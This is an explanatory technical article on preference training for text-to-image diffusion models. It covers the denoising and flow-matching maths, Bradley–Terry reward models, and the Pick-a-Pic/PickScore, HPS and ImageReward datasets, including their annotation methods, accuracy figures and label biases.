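# Aligning text-to-image diffusion models with human preferences: how feedback is collected and how it reaches the model

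## Diffusion models and training on preferences

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written prompt. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, so its pictures resemble those in the collection. In preference training, which comes later, people choose the picture they like best from two or more made for the same prompt, and developers use these choices to adjust the model so that it makes more pictures like the chosen ones.

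Diffusion models are trained on preferences at a later stage because resembling the training images and pleasing a user are different goals. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) note that attempts to make diffusion training follow the likelihood of the data more strictly often led to worse pictures. Preference training comes from work on language models, which are still the subject of most of the research. In the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) found that 98% of alignment studies dealt with language models and 2% with diffusion models, according to a count updated in July 2025. Image developers do use the approach, though, and Stability AI applied it to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3.

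### Adding noise and removing it

The standard procedure comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel's *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Write x_0 for a clean image and x_t for a copy of it at noise level t, where t runs from 0 to T. Ho and colleagues set T to 1,000. The noisy copy is a weighted sum of the image and the noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, with one random number for each value in the image, and ᾱ_t is a fixed number that falls from almost 1 at the first level to almost 0 at the last. With their schedule, the weights at t = 500 are about 0.28 on the image and 0.96 on the noise. At t = 1,000 the image's weight is about 0.006, so x_T is practically pure noise. The formula gives the noisy image at any level directly, so computing x_500 doesn't require adding noise 500 times.

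For one training update, the program draws an image from the collection, a random noise level t and some noise ε, and mixes the image and noise at that level to get x_t. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise as ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ is the network's weights. The update adjusts the weights to lower the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Ho and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the probability of the training images, then dropped the weighting the derivation produced. On the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the simpler loss gave a slightly worse bound on likelihood but much better pictures.

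Sampling runs the other way. The sampler draws x_T at random. At every level from T down to 1, the network estimates the noise in x_t, and the sampler subtracts a scaled part of that estimate and adds a small amount of new noise (none at the last step):

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

Here α_t is the one-step counterpart of ᾱ_t, z is the new noise, and σ_t is its size. Each denoising step is therefore a random draw from a bell curve whose centre the network computes. The full sequence from x_T to x_0 is called the trajectory. Later samplers often need only a few dozen steps, and some add no new noise.

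At any point along the trajectory, one can ask what the finished picture will be. Solving the mixing formula for x_0 gives the predicted clean image:

x̂_0 = [x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √ᾱ_t

Early in sampling, the model's estimate of the finished picture is a blur, because many pictures are still compatible with x_t. When Ho and colleagues tracked this estimate, large features appeared first and details last. They also froze x_t at various noise levels and had the model finish the picture several times from each. The finished faces shared only large-scale features when x_t was very noisy, and everything except fine detail when it was slightly noisy. Composition therefore settles early and texture late, so a fault in a finished picture can originate at almost any stage of sampling.

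### Latents and the guidance scale

The network also takes the prompt as input. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) is the work behind the first Stable Diffusion models. In its design, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and attention layers inside the network combine these vectors with each region of the image.

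Rombach and colleagues also moved noising and denoising from pixels to latents, which are smaller grids of numbers that represent pictures. Training the strongest pixel-based models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that nobody can see. The team first trained an encoder to compress pictures into latents and a decoder to turn latents back into pictures. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. In such a system x_0 is strictly speaking a latent, and a person can judge it only after the decoder has run. Ho and colleagues had earlier used "latents" for the noisy images x_1 to x_T.

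Samplers usually push the model to follow the prompt more closely than it would if left alone. The usual technique is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the prompt with a blank at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. During sampling they run it both ways at every step and extrapolate:

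ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, blank) + s · [ε_θ(x_t, prompt) − ε_θ(x_t, blank)]

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values push the result past that prediction, further from what the model would draw without a prompt. (Ho and Salimans's parameter w equals s − 1.) Larger values also reduce variety. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that diversity scores fall as the guidance weight rises from 3.5 to 7.5. Guidance doesn't change the network's weights, so the same model can produce quite different pictures at two settings, and differences between two models' pictures may be partly due to different guidance scales.

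### Flow matching

Many newer generators are flow-matching models. They are close relatives of the diffusion model, with a simpler path between image and noise. The common version, rectified flow, uses a straight line. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, write it as

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

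with t running from 0 to 1, so that pure noise, x_T elsewhere, sits at t = 1. Along this line the velocity is constant, ε − x_0, and the network learns to predict it from x_t and t, again by squared error. The velocity points from image to noise. The sampler therefore starts at the noise end and moves against it in small steps: x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · v_θ(x_t, t). After the random start there is usually no more randomness. The predicted clean image is also simpler, x_t − t · v_θ(x_t, t), as *h-Flow* (2026) derives it.

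Sampling needs more than one step, even though the line between each image and its noise is straight, because many pairs of image and noise can produce the same x_t. The network learns the average velocity over all those pairs, and following these averages gives a curved path. At the noise end, the best possible prediction of the image is the average of all the training images.

Noise prediction and rectified flow are closer than their formulas suggest. Esser and colleagues rewrite the flow loss as a weighted version of the noise-prediction loss, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats both as ways of learning a velocity field that carries noise to data. Esser and colleagues also trained 61 formulations on two datasets and ranked them under many sampling settings. Plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67, well behind an ordinary noise-prediction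 model at 2.88. Rectified flow took the lead, with an average rank of 1.54, only when they sampled the middle values of t more often during training, where the prediction is hardest. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes rectified flow as the general choice of current advanced generators.

### How language models learn from comparisons

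Preference training for images follows a pipeline first built for language models. A language model first learns to continue text and then to imitate example answers. Annotators then read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt c and an answer x and outputs a number, r(c, x).

A comparison contains no numbers, so something has to connect choices to scores. That is the job of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952:

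P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a reward model gives one image a score of 1.2 and another 0.7. The difference is 0.5, and 1/(1 + e^−0.5) is about 0.62, so the model predicts that the first image will win 62% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.7 would also give 62%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, and a single score means nothing by itself.

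Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become more probable. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner. In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the annotator chose the first image and 0.97 if the annotator chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. The Plackett–Luce model extends this approach to rankings of several items by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item.

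The rule makes the strong assumption that every answer can be placed on one scale and that disagreement is chance variation around it. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit these preferences. Liu and colleagues write that such cycles arise naturally when many people give feedback.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient method makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The quantity to maximise is

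average of r(c, x) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

where p_θ is the model in training and p_ref the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL term is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of log(p_θ(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)). It is zero while the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets how much that costs. For a given β the ideal result is known exactly: it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With a score difference of 0.5, a β of 0.5 raises the odds of the better answer over the worse one by a factor of about 2.7. A β of 0.1 raises them by a factor of about 148.

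The KL penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, learned from a limited set of comparisons. Liu and colleagues explain that as training for a higher score moves a model away from its starting point, its true quality first rises and then falls, a pattern known as reward hacking. They add that the penalty can also limit real improvement, so the choice of β is a compromise. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs.

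### What changes when the output is a picture

The pipeline's KL penalty and policy gradient both use p_θ(x|c), the probability that the model produces output x given prompt c. This is easy to compute for text, because a language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.09.

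A diffusion model has no such product for a finished picture. Countless trajectories could end in the same x_0, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

p_θ(x_0|c) = ∫ p_θ(x_0, x_1, …, x_T | c) dx_1 … dx_T

Nobody can compute that integral for a real model, as *PopAlign* (2024) points out, and *Linear-DPO* (2026) starts from the same obstacle. The KL-penalised objective for images can be written down, as *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) does, but it can't be evaluated. Each denoising step, however, is a draw from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, so its probability can be computed exactly, as Black and colleagues emphasise. Methods that avoid computing the image's probability work with single steps or with a bound. A flow-matching model that adds no randomness during sampling doesn't provide step probabilities either.

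People can judge only the finished image. In the formulation of Black and colleagues, the reward is zero at every step except the one that yields x_0. Language models also usually receive one reward for a whole answer, but a person can read a partial answer and point to the sentence where the reasoning went wrong. Halfway through denoising, x_t looks like static and the predicted clean image can still be blurry, so no annotator can tell which step went wrong.

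A preference label records which picture an annotator chose, but not why. For the prompt "a blue cup on top of a red book", one picture might be lovely but have the cup beside the book, while another is dull but has everything in the right place. The annotator's click is recorded the same way whatever the reason for it. At least four qualities can affect the choice: faithfulness to the prompt, realism, beauty and harmlessness. (VisionPrefer, a dataset annotated by the vision-language model GPT-4 Vision, has separate scores for roughly these four.) A reward model that learns from single clicks has to combine them into one number, with weights that depend on who the annotators were and which pairs they saw. Labels on text mix qualities too, but Liu and colleagues argue that images are harder because visual taste is more subjective and feedback on pictures is sparser and noisier. They offer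 this as a judgement and don't measure the difference.

### The older automatic measures

Before reward models for images existed, researchers relied on automatic measures, and these still turn up in most result tables.

- **FID** (Fréchet inception distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using the statistics of features from a pretrained image classifier. Lower is better, and the prompt plays no part.
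- **CLIP score** is a scaled cosine similarity between an image and its prompt, computed with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.
- **The LAION aesthetic predictor** is a linear model on top of CLIP's image features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10. It ignores the prompt, and Black and colleagues observe that the highest-rated images in its training data are mostly artworks.

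FID describes a whole set of images, so it can't choose between two pictures. It also depends on the set of real images: Ho and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. The other two measures can choose, and Liu and colleagues gather figures on how often the choice agrees with people's, where guessing would give 50%. On three collections of human choices the results are modest:

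| Measure | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 54.3% | 60.8% | 71.2% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4% | 56.8% | 72.6% |

The aesthetic predictor does about as well as CLIP score without using the prompt, which suggests that looks alone account for a fair share of people's choices, at least in HPD v2. The results also depend heavily on the dataset, since the same measure is close to guessing on one and right nearly three times in four on another.

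Two questions recur in the work on image preferences from 2023 to 2026. The first is what a person's choice between two images measures, and whether other people or a differently worded question would have produced a different reward. The second is how to use a judgment of the finished image, x_0, to train each of the denoising steps that produced it.

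## Pick-a-Pic: choices by people making their own pictures

Companies that run image generators can record which pictures their users keep, but in early 2023 outside researchers had no large collection of such choices. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe a public web app they built to gather one. People came to the app to make pictures for themselves and agreed to let the team publish their prompts and choices. The person judging each picture was therefore the one who had asked for it and knew what it was supposed to show.

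### How the app collects a choice

The user writes a prompt and the app shows two pictures. The user clicks on the better one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected picture with a new one and the user chooses again, until they edit or clear the prompt. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, several variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The app also varied the guidance scale, so some pairs compare two models and others compare two settings of the same model.

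Kirstain and colleagues tried three layouts in a pilot: four pictures without a tie option, two pictures without one, and two pictures with one. People used the app most, and agreed with each other most often, when they saw two pictures and could declare a tie. The team gives no figures for this and doesn't explain it. A likely reason is that without a tie option, a user who finds two pictures equally good must pick at random, and the data doesn't distinguish that pick from a real preference.

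The users were unpaid, so the team needed other ways to prevent careless or abusive clicking. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team watched the activity logs and banned people who made sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures, ran several copies of the app at once, or made choices implausibly fast. It also blocked prompts that contained forbidden phrases. The team capped each user at 1,000 choices and raised the cap from time to time.

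By the time of the paper the app had gathered 968,965 choices from 6,394 users. The paper's experiments use an earlier, filtered version with 583,747 training examples, which came from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. That is about 16 choices per prompt and 133 per user. The team set aside another 500 examples for validation and 500 for testing, each with a different prompt by a different user, so that a few enthusiasts couldn't dominate the test. A second release, Pick-a-Pic v2, has about a million examples, and Diffusion-DPO trains image generators directly on its pairs. (Arena's training run in 2026 used five million votes.)

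### The same picture in many pairs

Because the winner stays on the screen, the pairs depend on one another. If picture A beats B, C and D in turn and then loses to E, the data will contain four pairs, all including A, and no direct comparison of B with C. Leaving ties aside, every picture except the user's final favourite loses exactly once, however good it is.

The counts for v2 fit this pattern. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) reports 959,040 pairs and 1,029,802 distinct combinations of prompt and picture, and *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reports about 59,000 prompts. If each prompt starts with two pictures and each later pair adds one, there should be about 1.02 million pictures, which is very close to the reported count. There would be about 1.9 million if every pair had two new pictures. Because so many pairs share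 a picture, a million of them hold less information than a million separate comparisons would.

Later researchers have handled this in different ways. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* regroups the pairs into one list of pictures per prompt. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) uses a single "good" or "bad" label for each picture, but many pictures had won some comparisons and lost another. Counting a picture as good if it had won at least once gave better results than requiring it to win every time. That makes sense for this app, since a picture that survives several rounds before a better one replaces it is still one the user liked.

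The users also selected themselves. The team recruited them on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, so they were people who already enjoyed making pictures with AI in 2023. They asked for things like a panda as a mad scientist or a giant ninja teddy bear. By contrast, the captions in MS-COCO, the photograph collection researchers usually used to test image generators, describe things like kitchens, mopeds and birthday cakes. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) regard the origin of the data as both its main strength and its main weakness. The prompts and choices are real, but the tastes are those of an online community of creators, and the app's loop of keeping and replacing pictures may add biases of its own. In most pairs, for instance, the user has already seen and approved one of the pictures.

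### PickScore

Kirstain and colleagues used the choices to train a reward model, PickScore. It has the same structure as CLIP: a text encoder turns the prompt c into a vector, an image encoder turns the picture x into another, and the score is their inner product times a learned constant T:

r(c, x) = T · E_text(c) · E_image(x)

The team started from CLIP's weights. Fine-tuning shifted the vectors so that the pictures users chose got higher scores than the ones they rejected. It ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, less than one pass through the data, and took under an hour on eight graphics processors.

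The loss extends the Bradley–Terry rule to ties. The rule turns the scores of the two pictures into predicted chances of winning, p̂_1 and p̂_2. The user's answer becomes a pair of target numbers: (1, 0) if the first picture won, (0, 1) if the second did, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The loss is the KL divergence between target and prediction:

L = p_1 · log(p_1 / p̂_1) + p_2 · log(p_2 / p̂_2)

When one picture won, the loser's term counts as zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With the earlier example's scores of 1.2 and 0.7, the loss is about 0.474 if the first picture won and 0.974 if the second did. If the user declared a tie, the predicted chances of about 0.622 and 0.378 give a loss of 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.622) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.378), or about 0.031.

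The loss for this tie is small because the two scores are already close. If the scores were 4 apart, the loss would be about 1.33. The loss for a tie is zero only when the scores are equal, so training on ties pulls scores together, whereas training on wins pushes them apart. The team also weighted each example in inverse proportion to the number of examples with the same prompt, so a user who clicked forty times on one prompt doesn't count forty times as much as a user who clicked once.

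### Choices taken from Discord

At about the same time, in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) used choices that people had already made on a server of the chat platform Discord. Users there sent prompts to a bot that ran Stable Diffusion and returned several pictures, usually four. A user who liked one could send it back to get refined versions. Wu and colleagues exported the chat history and counted each request for refinement as a choice. This gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 users among 98,807 pictures.

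In both datasets, people judge pictures made from their own prompts. The Discord users, however, were picking a picture to work on further, so they might choose a promising composition over a more polished picture. They could not declare a tie, and those who liked none of the pictures left no choice to record. The pictures in a Discord batch also had the same settings and differed only in their random noise, whereas a pair in Pick-a-Pic can come from different models or guidance scales.

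Wu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on these choices and called the result the Human Preference Score, or HPS. It is 100 times the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the picture's. To improve Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used HPS to sort newly generated pictures into good and bad, put "Weird image." in front of the bad ones' prompts, and trained the generator on both groups together. During sampling, they replaced the blank prompt normally used in classifier-free guidance with those words, so guidance pushed the result away from weird images. In a test with five participants, most of them chose the adapted model's picture for 72 of 100 prompts. They compared the adapted model only with the original, so some of the gain may come from the roughly 200,000 attractive real pictures that were also in the training set.

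### Guessing what someone else wanted

To test PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues had it predict the users' answers in the 500 test examples. A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer, half a point if either the prediction or the answer is a tie but not both, and nothing otherwise. PickScore predicts a tie when the two images' predicted chances of winning differ by less than a threshold, which the team chose on the validation set. They ran the same test on HPS, ImageReward (a reward model trained on paid annotators' rankings), older measures, and human annotators.

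| Predictor | Accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 56.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8% |
| CLIP | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| HPS | 66.7% |
| Human annotators | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

Guessing scores more than 50% here because of the ties. Someone who always answered "tie" would get half a point for every ordinary example and a full point for every tie, for a total of 56.8% if 68 of the 500 answers are ties. The aesthetic predictor therefore did no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic, even though it scored slightly above 50%.

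Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result "superhuman" in the narrow sense that it predicts a user's choice slightly better than a stranger does. The human annotators were the researchers' friends and colleagues. They saw the prompt and the two pictures but didn't know what the user had in mind, much of which a short prompt often leaves out. PickScore lacked this information too, but it had been trained on half a million choices by the same community of users. The result doesn't show that PickScore judges pictures better than people do, or that it identifies what users want better than they can themselves.

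Even in this narrow sense the lead is small, at 12.5 points out of 500. With a test set of that size, the chance selection of examples can shift a result by about two percentage points. *PAL* (2024) uses a larger test of 7,804 pairs from v2, with no ties and no overlap with PickScore's training data. PickScore got 68.0% of them right, where guessing gives 50%. It got 74.2% on v2 test pairs that do overlap with its training data, so testing it on all of v2 will overstate its accuracy.

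The Discord data show the same gap between users and outsiders. When Wu and colleagues asked people to guess which of up to four pictures a user had chosen, the guesses were right 42.0% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the model behind HPS and 26.1% for random guessing. Outsiders also often disagreed with one another. In a separate test on pairs of pictures from Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, an image generator from OpenAI, two participants agreed 63.5% of the time on average. Labels from outsiders would therefore have produced a noticeably different dataset, and probably a different reward model.

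### Ranking generators and picking one picture in a hundred

Predicting single choices is hard, but the errors partly cancel out in comparisons of whole models. Kirstain and colleagues made a picture for each of 100 MS-COCO captions with each of nine generators, then had annotators rank the results. The generators' win rates according to PickScore correlated at 0.917 with their win rates according to the annotators. For FID, which ignores the prompt, the correlation was −0.900, so the generators that people liked best tended to have the worst FID.

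The team suggests guidance as the explanation. The nine generators were three models, each run at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. Higher guidance tends to give more vivid pictures, which people usually like, but those pictures look less like the amateur photographs in MS-COCO, so FID gets worse. The −0.900 may therefore reflect the effect of guidance more than how FID would rank nine unrelated models.

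A second test used 14,000 choices by the app's users among 45 combinations of model and guidance scale. The team turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses, and did the same with each score's predictions. The correlation between the ratings from predictions and those from users' choices was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP. PickScore had an advantage because it was trained on choices in the same app among pictures from the same generators.

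PickScore can also improve results without changing the generator, by selecting the highest-scoring picture from many. For each of 100 prompts, the team made 100 pictures with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, using five random starts for each of 20 versions of the prompt, most of them with added phrases such as "award-winning". Annotators preferred PickScore's top picture to CLIP's in 71.3% of comparisons and to the aesthetic predictor's in 85.1%. They preferred it to a random picture from the same 100 in 82.0% of comparisons, but to a random picture from the unaltered prompt in only 71.4%, which suggests that the added phrases made the average picture worse.

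### Beauty and the prompt

Kirstain and colleagues observe that when PickScore and CLIP rank a pair differently, PickScore often gives the higher score to the more beautiful picture, sometimes even though it matches the prompt less well. Wu and colleagues found the same tendency in HPS. PickScore still takes the prompt into account. In the test with 100 pictures, its choice matched the prompt better than the aesthetic predictor's 90.5% of the time, as measured by CLIP. Its choice was also more beautiful than CLIP's for 68.5% of the prompts, as measured by the aesthetic predictor.

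The tendency may come from the users themselves. Pham and colleagues show examples from Pick-a-Pic v2 in which people chose the more photorealistic picture even though it missed some details of the style in the prompt, while the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL favoured the one that kept to the requested style. A handful of examples can't show how common this is, but someone playing with a half-formed idea may accept a beautiful picture of something slightly different. A designer who needs exactly three chairs would choose differently, but a generator that learns from PickScore will follow the preferences of the more casual user.

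### What later work found in the labels

Most labels in Pick-a-Pic come from one click by one person. In *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed 25 people a pair of pictures for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration", and 18 preferred the one that the user had rejected. They treat such labels as minority preferences and separate them from mistakes, but the label alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), a successor to HPS with its own dataset, acknowledges the same problem in its datasheet. In Pick-a-Pic, the user may also have had something in mind that the 25 people couldn't know.

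Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong labels. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on v2 with Diffusion-DPO and scored its pictures with ImageReward. The average score rose from −0.15 to 0.16 with the original labels, but only to 0.00 when a random 20% of the labels were reversed. In another experiment, they replaced each label with the majority vote of the original label and four automatic scores, and the average rose to 0.32. ImageReward was one of those four scores, so the higher average is weaker evidence against the original labels than it looks.

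Many pairs also contain little information. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that in most v2 pairs the two pictures have similar PickScores. Such pictures often differ only in style, so another user could easily have chosen the other one. They selected about 0.5% of the data, favouring pairs with a large difference in score and prompts that were varied, well written and harmless. Human annotators preferred the pictures of a Stable Diffusion XL model trained on this selection 17% more than those of one trained on the full set. Training on the selection also took less than 1% of the computing time. The result doesn't show that the other 99.5% is worthless, because PickScore, which did much of the selecting, had learned from the full first release. Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing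 Through Preferences*, also suspect that large sets such as v2 contain many redundant pairs.

Even a correct label means only that one picture was better than the other. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows pictures from v2 that have visible defects and unnatural colours but won because the alternative was worse. Such a pair gives a generator no example of a good picture to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore built 512 pairs in which the winner is a professional photograph and the loser is the same photograph with its main subject badly repainted by an older model. Training on these pairs gave results comparable to those of ordinary preference training, though the results were measured mostly by automatic scores.

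Another remedy is to ask more people about each picture. For *HPSv3* (2025), a later member of the HPS family, 9 to 19 annotators scored each image in one part of the data, with a required agreement level of 0.9. A rule like this filters out careless clicks, but also real differences in taste. The judges are also no longer the people who wanted the pictures.

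## ImageReward: rankings by trained annotators

The users of Pick-a-Pic judged their own pictures by whatever standard they liked. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, took a different approach. They hired annotators, trained them with a written guide, and had them rank pictures that other people had asked for. The reward model they trained on these rankings is also called ImageReward. (The same paper introduces ReFL, a way of training a generator directly on the score.)

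### Choosing prompts and judging pictures

The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts written by Stable Diffusion users and the pictures generated from them. To avoid choosing many similar prompts, the team used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector and linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours. A program then picked prompts one at a time, favouring those with many unpicked neighbours. This gave 10,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 pictures from DiffusionDB.

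An annotator worked through each prompt in three stages:

1. **Check the prompt.** The annotator put it in one of 12 categories and flagged it if it was unclear, sexual, violent or defamatory, or contained personal information.
2. **Rate each picture.** The annotator gave scores from 1 to 7 for alignment (how well the picture matches the prompt), fidelity and overall quality. Fidelity means that things look as they should, so a unicorn has one horn and Spider-Man has two legs. Harmlessness had no scale, only boxes to tick for problems such as violent content.
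3. **Rank the pictures.** The annotator dragged them into five slots from best to worst. A slot could hold two pictures, which then counted as tied. The system didn't accept a ranking that contradicted the ratings.

The annotators came from a professional annotation company, and 95.8% had at least a college-level education. Applicants took a test, and the team rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and with the other annotators. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones to another annotator. These steps make the labels more consistent, but they also favour annotators who share the researchers' taste.

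The annotators knew less about each picture's purpose than a Pick-a-Pic user did. They read each prompt in a Chinese machine translation and searched online for unfamiliar words and artists.

### When the criteria conflict

A picture can match its prompt exactly and still show a person with three arms. The guide has rules for such conflicts:

- In most cases, fidelity and harmlessness count for more than alignment.
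- Alignment wins if one picture clearly matches the prompt better and is only slightly worse in other respects. This exception doesn't cover sensitive faults, such as errors in a person's body.
- If two pictures match the prompt equally well but are harmful in different ways, the one more likely to harm the user ranks lower. If that is unclear, they are tied.
- Repetition, such as a second body growing out of a horse, is a milder fault than other failures of fidelity. A more realistic picture with about the same alignment should still rank at least one slot higher.

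For anything else, annotators were to ask themselves which picture they would prefer to receive.

ImageReward therefore partly reflects the researchers' priorities, because they told annotators to put fidelity first. That instruction must have mattered often, since annotators found body problems in about 21% of the pictures. PickScore's tendency to favour beauty over the prompt, by contrast, may come from its users.

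### From a ranking to pairs

A ranking of k pictures gives up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four pictures and 36 for nine. In practice, nine pictures gave at most 32 pairs, because placing them in five slots left at least four pairs tied. After two months the team had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs, or about 15 per prompt.

These pairs are not independent. An annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, even if they never compared the two directly. Nine pictures can be ranked without ties in 362,880 ways, while 36 separate choices have almost 69 billion possible outcomes, most of which contain cycles that a ranking rules out. One mistake can also affect several pairs. An annotator who puts the best of nine pictures last gets all eight of its pairs wrong.

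Only one person ranked the pictures for each prompt, so that person's taste affects every pair from that prompt. The number of rankings (8,878) is a better guide to how much human opinion the dataset contains than the number of pairs (136,892). Xu and colleagues list the use of one annotator per prompt as a limitation and suggest using several.

### The reward model

ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and captions. PickScore combines the prompt and the picture only in the final inner product, but ImageReward's text encoder has cross-attention layers, which let it use information from different parts of the picture as it processes each word of the prompt. A small network then turns the combined features into a single number, r(c, x).

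The training loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Tied pictures have no winner and don't enter it.

The model quickly began to overfit, learning details of the training pairs that didn't help with new ones. The overlap between pairs may have contributed, since one picture can appear in eight of them. To reduce overfitting, the team froze some of BLIP's layers, leaving their weights unchanged during training. The best results came from freezing 70% of the transformer layers and carefully choosing the learning rate and batch size.

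### Accuracy and the amount of data

Xu and colleagues tested ImageReward on 6,399 pairs of pictures from 466 prompts kept out of training. It scored the annotator's preferred picture higher in 65.14% of pairs, compared with 57.76% for BLIP without preference training, 57.35% for the aesthetic predictor and 54.82% for CLIP score. In a separate test with eight pictures per prompt, the picture ImageReward scored highest was the annotator's favourite 39.6% of the time, compared with 27.2% for CLIP score and 12.5% for random guessing.

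More data helped, but slowly:

| Pretrained network | Training prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 1,000 | 63.07% |
| BLIP | 2,000 | 63.18% |
| BLIP | 4,000 | 64.71% |
| BLIP | 8,000 | 65.14% |
| CLIP | 4,000 | 61.87% |
| CLIP | 8,000 | 62.98% |

Using eight times as many prompts raised accuracy by about two percentage points. BLIP did as well with 1,000 prompts as CLIP did with 8,000, so the choice of network mattered about as much as the amount of data.

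PickScore scored 62.8% on this test, although it easily beats ImageReward on Pick-a-Pic. Each model does better on the kind of label it was trained on, so "human preference" means slightly different things in the two datasets.

### Ranking six generators

The team also checked whether ImageReward could rank whole generators. Six generators each made ten pictures for each of 100 prompts from real users. For each prompt, the researchers took the best picture from each generator, ranked the six, and counted how often each generator beat another. The table shows the resulting order and the rank each automatic measure gave the same generators.

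| Generator | People | ImageReward | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DALL·E 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

ImageReward's perfect correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only six generators and the judges were the researchers who had written the criteria. The comparison is also unfair to FID, which the researchers computed on pictures generated from MS-COCO captions, while the judges saw pictures generated from users' prompts. When ImageReward scored pictures generated from MS-COCO captions, its correlation with the judges' ranking fell to 0.77, and it ranked DALL·E 2 first, as FID did.

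### What disagreement says about the best possible accuracy

To measure agreement, Xu and colleagues had several people judge the same 778 pairs, from 40 other prompts. Two annotators chose the same picture 65.3% of the time on average, and two researchers did so 71.2% of the time. ImageReward also agreed with an annotator 65.3% of the time. A model could in principle agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other.

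Suppose a share m of people prefer the more popular picture in a pair. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². A model that always picks the more popular picture agrees with a random person with probability m, which is at least as high. If 80% of people prefer one picture, two people agree 68% of the time, while the model agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

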